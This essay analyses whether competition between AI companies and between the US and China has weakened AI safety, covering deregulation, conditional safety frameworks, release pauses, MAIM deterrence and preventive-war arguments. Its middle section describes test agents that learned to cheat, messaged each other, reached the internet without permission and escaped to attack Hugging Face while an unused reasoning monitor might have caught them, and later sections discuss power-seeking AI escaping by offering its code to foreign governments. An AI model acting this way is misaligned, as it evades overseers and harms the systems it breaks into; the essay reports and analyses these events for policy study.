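Game-theory models of an AI race predict that rivals will drop precautions that slow them down. We can now compare that prediction with the decisions governments and companies have made about AI safety. For each decision, it matters whether the people who made it had a competitor in mind, and whether that competitor was a foreign state or another company. Politicians in Washington usually name China, while companies more often name each other or no competitor at all.

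### Rules removed in the name of beating China

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Six months later, in *Winning the Race*, the White House called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" and told agencies to find and repeal federal rules that held it back. It also told them to review investigations the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden, and wanted them to steer AI-related funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration as determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, and warn of a race to the bottom in safety practices and the rules that govern them.

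The White House cited rivalry with China, but that rivalry may not have caused the decision. The same administration was loosening rules on oil drilling and car emissions, so it might have deregulated AI anyway. The plan also removed few protections against the most capable models, because few binding federal rules of that kind existed.

The argument about China was less successful in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters defended it partly by arguing that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump tried to get much the same result by executive order. He declared that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California had already passed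 a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents, and New York enacted a similar law that month.

In the spring of 2026, Trump put off signing his AI safety order, which concerned the testing of models, saying he feared losing ground to China. His own explanation is unusually direct evidence that rivalry affected a safety decision. By the autumn, however, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House was promoting an accord that favoured placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

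Companies have also found it useful to cite competition with China. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. In May 2025, at a Senate hearing about winning the AI race, he said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. He may have been sincere both times, as Chinese models had improved a great deal in between. But a licensing requirement would also have delayed OpenAI's products, even without Chinese competition.

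### Promises that depend on competitors

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and the protections they will add if a model has them. Several reserve the right to relax their commitments if a competitor is less careful.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause in the second version of its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

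Anthropic's policy has changed more. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. The policy originally made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A year later Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any case in which another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rolled back the promise to pause, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts.

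Anthropic said that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company replaced the promise with commitments to publish regular risk reports, and to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

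The best evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment comes from Anthropic, a company founded on caution, which gave up its central safety promise and named competitors as a reason. The competitors were other developers, not a foreign state, though rivalry between states played an indirect part. Anthropic also pointed out that policy had shifted towards competitiveness, which left it with little hope that the government would hold all developers to the same standard.

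A company can change a promise without removing a safeguard, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced that it has lowered its protections because of a competitor. There is also a reasonable argument for clauses that allow this, since withholding a dangerous ability does little good once anyone can get it elsewhere. But if several companies follow this argument, and each needs to be only slightly more careful than the least careful developer, one reckless release could lower everyone's standards.

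Companies may soon have reason to use these clauses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicted that many other models, including ones anyone can download, would soon match the hacking abilities of the company's own. California's law may do little to stop companies from lowering their safeguards, because a company that does so under a published clause would probably still be following its framework. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, but did not say what would happen to the clause about competitors.

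### Earlier releases and shorter tests

Competition can also weaken safety without anyone changing a policy, if companies leave less time for tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process said that OpenAI was under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. Its rivals were companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

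Both accounts could be true. Automated tests save time, and a test that once took a month may now take a day. But one tester recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. A company can find a problem like that in a week only if its automated tests already look for it.

A Chinese company has similarly sped up an American company's plans at least once. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Altman welcomed the new competitor and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". DeepSeek was a commercial rival, though, and Altman did not say that OpenAI would test less to meet the new dates.

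### Did haste cause the Hugging Face incident?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 changed more minds about how fast AI should advance than any theory had. The AI agents behind it had escaped while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down, along with AI's growing part in building its successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

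OpenAI's investigators blamed both the models' behaviour and gaps in the company's precautions. The agents had learned in training to cheat in increasingly elaborate ways, and kept trying when a task appeared impossible. OpenAI's internal tests lacked the protections it uses for customers. The company had built a system to monitor models' written reasoning but had not run it on these models. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

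OpenAI also had warnings in late May, when one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what those messages meant, and testing resumed within days. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until July 20, about a week after the worst of it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

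A laboratory with no competitors could have made the same two mistakes as OpenAI. The company said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and had run the tests with fewer protections because it wanted to know what the models could do. Competition may still have hurried OpenAI, since a company anxious about its rivals might well prefer to use its computing power for research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

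The outside investigation did not establish whether competition had weakened safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI, mostly about what the agents did and why. None of the questions concerned deadlines or competitors, and the investigators were not asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the causes in training or the company's response. In its own account, OpenAI mentions neither haste nor rivals as a cause. That is weak evidence that they played no part, because OpenAI was investigating itself and had little reason to volunteer such an explanation.

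Other companies had similar failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said within weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents, which had reached, among other places, a Medicare statistics portal in Australia. Competition might explain these similar failures, but so might the companies' shared method of training agents by rewarding success at difficult tasks.

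### Releases delayed and cancelled

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice held back finished models while its rivals were selling theirs, which suggests that competition does not always outweigh caution.

The first model was Astra. On August 7 OpenAI said it was slowing the release because the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slow a model's release over such abilities. OpenAI also stopped one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It attributed these decisions to the Hugging Face incident, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its own research, and did not mention competitors. It said the decisions had caused great cost and delay.

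The delay was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which requires stronger safeguards under the company's framework. Two days later, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes much stronger protections against harmful use. The delay may have been long enough, as the protections could have been well advanced by August, but it is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI ended it because the work was done or because the company could not wait any longer.

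Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a good sign. To her, pacing means a laboratory gives itself "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, cautions that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last. It also lists several senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI.

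OpenAI's next decision was a bigger commercial sacrifice. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It confirmed the cancellation on September 28, a day before its annual developer conference, which was a bad time to have no new model to sell (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*).

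This cancellation is good evidence that a safety test can stop a commercial launch, even in a crowded market. OpenAI's loss was limited, however, because it was still selling GPT-6 Astra and had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, available by late November. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to cancel, because customers who give an agent access to their files and accounts want it to report truthfully what it did.

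A careful company may not lose much time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might have been just as fast. If he is right, competition gives companies a reason to avoid carelessness that would set them back, but much less reason to avoid harming others. A company that hurries and gets lucky still ends up ahead of its rivals.

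### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Headlines at the end of November about the company "hitting pause" made the decision sound larger than it was. Anthropic's existing models remained available, and Amodei repeated that he considered stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

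Amodei said that Anthropic would use the delay to align its models better and protect them from theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. It will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports Amodei as saying that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard.

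Amodei blamed commercial competition for a race to the bottom that he called "very real", and he gave foreign rivals as a reason not to stop, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Nine months after saying that pausing alone could make the world less safe, Anthropic was slowing down without waiting for its competitors, and it had kept the freedom to decide how long the delay would last.

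The delay was six weeks, or about a tenth of a year. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well. He hoped that companies could gain this time by coordinating, without giving up "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This implies that he expects a company that takes the time alone to lose ground to its competitors.

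Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares, listed only on November 19, rose on news of the six-week delay. One rise in a share price proves little, since investors may have judged that a delay of that length would do no harm. But it suggests that executives can't assume every safety delay will frighten investors.

### What Moonshot gave up

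The clearest measurement of how much a precaution reduces a model's performance comes from Moonshot, a company in Beijing. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had on that test.

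Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. This matters more for a model that anyone can download, because the company cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it afterwards. The decision suggests that a Chinese developer may accept a weaker model for the sake of safety, even while competing with both American laboratories and other Chinese ones.

However, this sacrifice lowered Moonshot's test score without losing the company much business, because most customers don't pay for a model's ability to attack computers. A model that scores 81% is also still very capable of hacking, and anyone who wants it can get it. A precaution that made the model worse at writing ordinary software would be a harder test of the company's priorities.

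### Competing to be safer

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. When new employees have chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he has told them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best when the company setting the example is also the leader. He has an obvious interest in this theory, because it justifies Anthropic's efforts to stay at the front.

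Outside evaluation is a fair test of whether competition has weakened safety. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, whether or not its competitors did the same, and the evaluators had begun work by the end of November. Their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic also wants governments to require this of other leading developers, which would extend the burden to its rivals.

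OpenAI had let outsiders in before that, for a narrower purpose. The three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who were unpaid, spent six days at the company over three visits. They received more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning, most of them with small gaps. Wijk and colleagues called this an excellent precedent. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, but they could say whether they thought anything important was missing. Continuing access would let evaluators see decisions as the company made them, when a warning might still change the outcome.

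Competition isn't the only possible reason for these improvements. AI company employees had signed an open letter calling for pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that followed. Those employees could leave for a rival, which gives their opinions some force. But the pauses also came after an embarrassing attack, when politicians and the press were watching. The commentator Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses and hoped that next time the companies would act before any "absurd loss of control events".

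### Companies without competitors

Nobody can observe how OpenAI would test its models without competition from Anthropic, Google or China, so the nearest substitute is to compare its testing over time. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, when it had a comfortable lead, and tested later models for much less time once that lead was gone. This is what one would expect if competition weakened safety. But over the same period OpenAI also grew enormously, automated much of its testing and began releasing models far more often, and any of these changes could have shortened the tests by itself.

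Without rivals, OpenAI might test each model for a year, but it might also have less money for safety research, and its employees would have nowhere to take their objections. It could also have treated the attack on Hugging Face as a freak accident, because no other laboratory would have found the same behaviour in its own models.

The public record is also uneven. A company that cancels a launch usually announces it and gets some credit, while one that drops a test to meet a deadline has a strong incentive not to disclose it. The known cases may therefore make the industry look more careful than it is. Leaks have the opposite effect, because people who leak are usually unhappy about something.

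Evaluators inside the companies could collect better evidence. They could record when a safety team asked for more time, whether the team got it, and whether a manager who refused mentioned a competitor's launch. With enough records, researchers could check whether refusals became more common in the weeks after a rival released a model. The effect of competition with China would be harder to detect, because that competition is constant and affects companies mostly through the rules governments decide not to impose.

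## Would rivals let one country get there first?

In most models of an AI race, a country that falls behind can only go faster or take more risks. A real government could also try to stop the leader. If it believes superintelligence would give its rival a decisive strategic advantage, it has to act before the rival succeeds, because afterwards it would be too weak.

### The logic of preventive war

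A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later and would rather fight now. Nuclear powers have considered preventive attacks to stop a rival's nuclear programme. In 1963 the Kennedy administration asked Moscow about stopping China's programme, possibly by force. Moscow was not interested, and China tested its first bomb the following year. In 1969 Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if they attacked Chinese nuclear sites, but they never did.

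*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, asks whether AGI could tempt a country to attack a rival preventively. According to *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, the paper's answer depends on how large a shift in power a government expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would stand to lose, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and think the first country to adopt it will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a government that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

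The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers three scenarios and rates the probability of war as low in absolute terms. The researchers think an attack is more likely when a country wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. The country most tempted to attack may therefore be the leader, once it has AGI and sees a rival about to catch up.

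A government that doubts superintelligence is possible has no reason to fight over it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, which would lower the risk of war but also leave them careless about losing control of AI. Clark sees a related dilemma for government advisers, since a leader who fully understands what AI might do could become more willing to attack. President Trump calls an AI takeover a hoax, but he also says "whoever wins AI, wins", so he might still act to stop China from winning.

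Nuclear weapons are a stronger reason for restraint, because the two countries closest to superintelligence both have them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) add that an attacker might hope to keep the war small by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles. A government might be more willing to try such an attack because it seems less likely to bring nuclear retaliation.

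Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and neither Gulf state has nuclear weapons, so the bombing is weak evidence of what China or the United States would risk.

A rival could slow the leading country without attacking its territory by cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and American AI companies depend on them. China claims Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. But cutting off chips would hold up new data centres while leaving existing ones running, so it would do little to stop a superintelligence project that was months from success. It would work best years earlier, when a government would have the least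 evidence that it needed to act.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the temptation to attack as a source of stability. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt had chaired the commission that called for American leadership in AI in 2021. Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time, but left within months to lead Meta's attempt to build superintelligence.

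The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state acts earlier, wrecking a rival's AI project before it succeeds. If everyone expects this, nobody has much to gain by racing. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument, Hendrycks and Schmidt imagine China on the verge of a self-improving superintelligence and the United States threatening cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. They expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to treat an American project the same way. Putin would have a particular reason to, since Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first.

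The threatened attacks would escalate in steps. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, describes them in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether the milder steps are enough.

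Deterrence works only if states can see what their rivals are building, can damage it, and have some idea of what would provoke each other. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the first two conditions already hold. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

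For the third condition, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation without human researchers. It also recommends that governments discuss such lines, inspect each other's data centres, and avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. MAIM is therefore both a forecast of how states will behave and advice on making that behaviour less dangerous, and the advice could be good even if the forecast is wrong.

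### Where is the red line?

Radar can detect a nuclear launch within minutes, but progress in AI is gradual and partly hidden, as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They warn that a country could advance in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. China and the United States might also disagree about how dangerous a given step was.

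Abecassis thinks fully automated research is about the latest point at which anyone could draw the line. By then a rival might have little time to notice and respond. He also finds the argument circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to secure those inspections by threatening to punish its rival for crossing it. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten something else the rival values, which looks much more like blackmail.

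Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to interfere. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

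Wildeford and Delaney use the same American threat to reach the opposite conclusion. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. If that threat deters China from attacking power stations, it might also deter China from attacking data centres, and then nobody would enforce MAIM. The example supports vague red lines in general, but it supports a red line against sabotaging AI projects at least as well as one against seeking AI dominance.

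A large blackout is also easier to recognise than an intelligence recursion. AI already does a growing share of the work of building new AI, and no particular day will mark when people stop mattering to that work. The two governments could at least discuss their concerns through the AI incident channel they agreed to open in September 2026.

### Would sabotage be enough?

The Stuxnet worm, the best-known act of industrial sabotage by computer, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Abecassis cites an estimate that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware may be harder to cripple, because different organisations run different machines in different places, and operators can cut the power when they notice an attack. Developers also watch a model closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong.

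Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players act as governments in an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, only more slowly. In the games he had seen, espionage, cyberattacks and even missile strikes never halted the work completely. He admits these games are a limited sample. Katzke and Futerman cite a different war game in which the countries behind in the race regularly turned to direct military conflict. Neither result is good evidence of what real governments would do, since players don't have to live with the consequences.

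If sabotage only delays a project, its value depends on how far behind the saboteur is. A country six months behind could catch up by delaying the leader for six months, if its own work continued undisturbed, but a country five years behind would have to keep attacking for five years. MAIM may therefore suit China better than Russia, even though Russia has less hope of winning in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

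RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a more basic problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they wrote that a country loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. A government that expects to lose its programme either way may as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. To change that government's mind, the rival would have to threaten more than the programme, which means moving to the most dangerous steps of the escalation ladder.

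Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. Other states could push that government towards safer methods by linking sabotage to the riskiest ones, such as intelligence recursion. It would have to spend money and time on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This defence is reasonable, but it shows only that MAIM could slow a determined rival down, which is less than the words "mutual assured" suggest.

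The two sides also disagree about whether it matters if the victim of an attack can identify the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney say that advanced AI could make the culprit hard to identify, so a victim wouldn't know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project whoever carries it out. But they also want early, mild attacks to act as warnings, and an attack is of little use as a warning if the victim mistakes it for an equipment failure, such as a broken cooling system.

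Rehman and colleagues also objected that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", and that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja call the sabotage self-defence, because the rival is the one seeking total power. They argue that a race to superintelligence would create the danger of mistaken attacks even if nobody had thought of MAIM. That is fair, but treating sabotage as legitimate could make governments quicker to use it.

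### Fortify the data centres or leave them exposed?

Much of RAND's advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Clark reports that the RAND study of preventive attack recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attacker would gain less from hitting any one of them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the great powers.

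Fortification may be safer once it is complete, but *Against racing to AGI* identifies a drawback. If projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals who still wanted to stop them would have only missiles left. The most dangerous time could be during construction, because a rival would see its chance to use milder methods disappearing. Protection against theft raises the same difficulty, because it helps the leader keep its lead but also takes away the rival's most peaceful way of catching up.

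Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or to large concentrations of chips in data centres. Inspectors can see these more easily than they can judge what a model does, but countries would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least get them later. Wildeford and Delaney describe an opposite strategy, in which the United States would hide and fortify its projects and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would leave the United States a chance of winning.

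In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later put rough probabilities on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. One reason for doubt is that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If China does expect that loss of power, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months and, if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these probabilities give about a 25% chance that MAIM is correct as a forecast.

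Delaney's numbers also imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, though he does not calculate this himself. That would not necessarily mean a world war, but it is the outcome MAIM's supporters most want to avoid. His numbers are personal judgements, and he says reasonable people could also disagree about whether MAIM is desirable. Someone who thinks alignment needs a long pause might accept a risk of war to get one, while someone who mainly fears nuclear war would not.

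### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman use the danger of attack as part of a larger argument, that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should want to avoid a race. One can set it out in six steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. Governments understand this and put their own survival first.
3. A state that expected to lose the race would therefore try to steal the leader's work or attack it.
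4. Such an advantage could come only from very fast progress, which would make the machine harder to control.
5. Whoever controlled the machine would also have overwhelming power at home.
6. So each state would do best if nobody built it, and would hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

Katzke and Futerman borrow the first two steps from supporters of a race and argue only about what follows from them.

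For step 3, they see only three ways that a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might keep its project secret, which is unlikely when the work needs enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety. The last possibility is the most awkward for supporters of a race, because they usually want a comfortable lead so that they can be careful, and such a lead is what would most frighten the country behind.

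If rivals can steal the leader's models, they can keep up, and the leader gains little from racing. Security good enough to prevent theft gives rivals more reason to attack. Very strict security could also force the leader to concentrate its work in one place, which would make that work easier to destroy.

Step 4 contains two claims about loss of control. The first, that it would be catastrophic, follows almost directly from step 1, since a machine able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. The second is that loss of control would be more likely. Katzke and Futerman reason that rivals would keep up or intervene in time if progress were gradual, so a decisive advantage implies a sudden leap, which would leave researchers little time to learn how to control the resulting system. The second claim is less certain, because a country might gain a decisive advantage over a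 decade through faster economic growth while its rivals hesitated.

Step 5 concerns the small group that would control a superintelligence, such as a company, a project leader or part of the security services. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, which makes a coup difficult, but a machine built to obey might not refuse. Katzke and Futerman think the superintelligence would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and that nobody is likely to work out how to do this in a secret, hurried project. An American victory could then destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Of the three dangers, however, this one gives governments the least reason to hold back, because a president or party leader who expected to control the machine might welcome the extra power.

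The argument depends mostly on step 1, the claim that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. If that claim is false, rivals have much less reason to attack the leader, and much of the leader's reason to race disappears too. Someone who wants the United States to be ahead for the sake of its industry and ordinary military strength can therefore reject step 1 and, with it, the argument's conclusion. Katzke and Futerman accept this, since they think a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

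The conclusion in step 6 also depends on how large the dangers are. In the illustrative game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. Even poor inspections might therefore provide enough trust.

Another of their examples requires much more trust. Suppose the United States thinks that its own project has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either use it to dominate the United States or lose control of it. A government that cared only about survival would go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it was more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. The example leaves out war and the threat to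 democracy, which Katzke and Futerman want governments to count. If these raised the total risk of going ahead to 50%, the government would need to be just over 50% sure. The case for restraint is therefore strongest for people who think superintelligence is both decisive and very dangerous to build.

### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in October 2026 from assumptions that are easier to accept. Their argument has four main premises:

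1. At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States.
2. A race would make war more likely.
3. A race would make loss of control more likely.
4. China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke a race that might otherwise not happen.

The second premise does not depend on superintelligence being decisive, or even possible. A race would speed up the development of military AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to allow retaliation even after an attack had killed the leadership, is a partial precedent. Several countries have since given assurances that people will stay in charge of such decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would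 honor them. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its military networks.

AI could make some wars less likely. It might give governments better information, help them check that others are keeping arms agreements, and be less prone than people to anger or wishful thinking. Nobody knows whether these benefits would outweigh the dangers. But a race would probably bring the dangers before the benefits, because armed forces can adopt AI without a rival's consent, while arms control needs both sides to agree.

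The third premise matters most, because it gives even a country sure of winning a reason to hesitate. Developers can reward an AI for doing what they want, but they often can't tell why it does it. It may have learned some other goal that produces the same behaviour in training. Gaining power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal, and so would staying switched on. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

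Rivalry could also help a machine escape. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines a superintelligence sending its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world. A government about to lose the race would find such an offer hard to refuse.

The first premise is true of any race, but by itself it is a poor reason not to race, because a country that holds back can also lose, and is more likely to if its rival keeps going. Rendall and colleagues therefore need the fourth premise to turn the risk of being overtaken into an argument for restraint. If China would speed up mainly in response to an American race, then racing could create the competitor Washington fears. But if China is already racing as fast as it can, American restraint would make being overtaken more likely, leaving only the dangers of war and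 loss of control as reasons not to race.

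## Can being ahead make AI safer?

Many people who want their country to lead in AI accept that superintelligence could escape control or start a war. They want a lead because of those dangers, since a country with no rival close behind has time to stop and check its work. They claim that it matters who wins, that a lead gives a country time, and that fast progress reduces uncertainty. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a lead would give time to whichever country held it, and fast progress might calm a rivalry even if both countries reached superintelligence together.

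### Does it matter who wins?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner worries that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always had to fear coups and uprisings, but one with superintelligence could rely on robot soldiers and police that never disobey, and have AI check every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He writes that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, and he trusts systems in which people can notice and correct mistakes.

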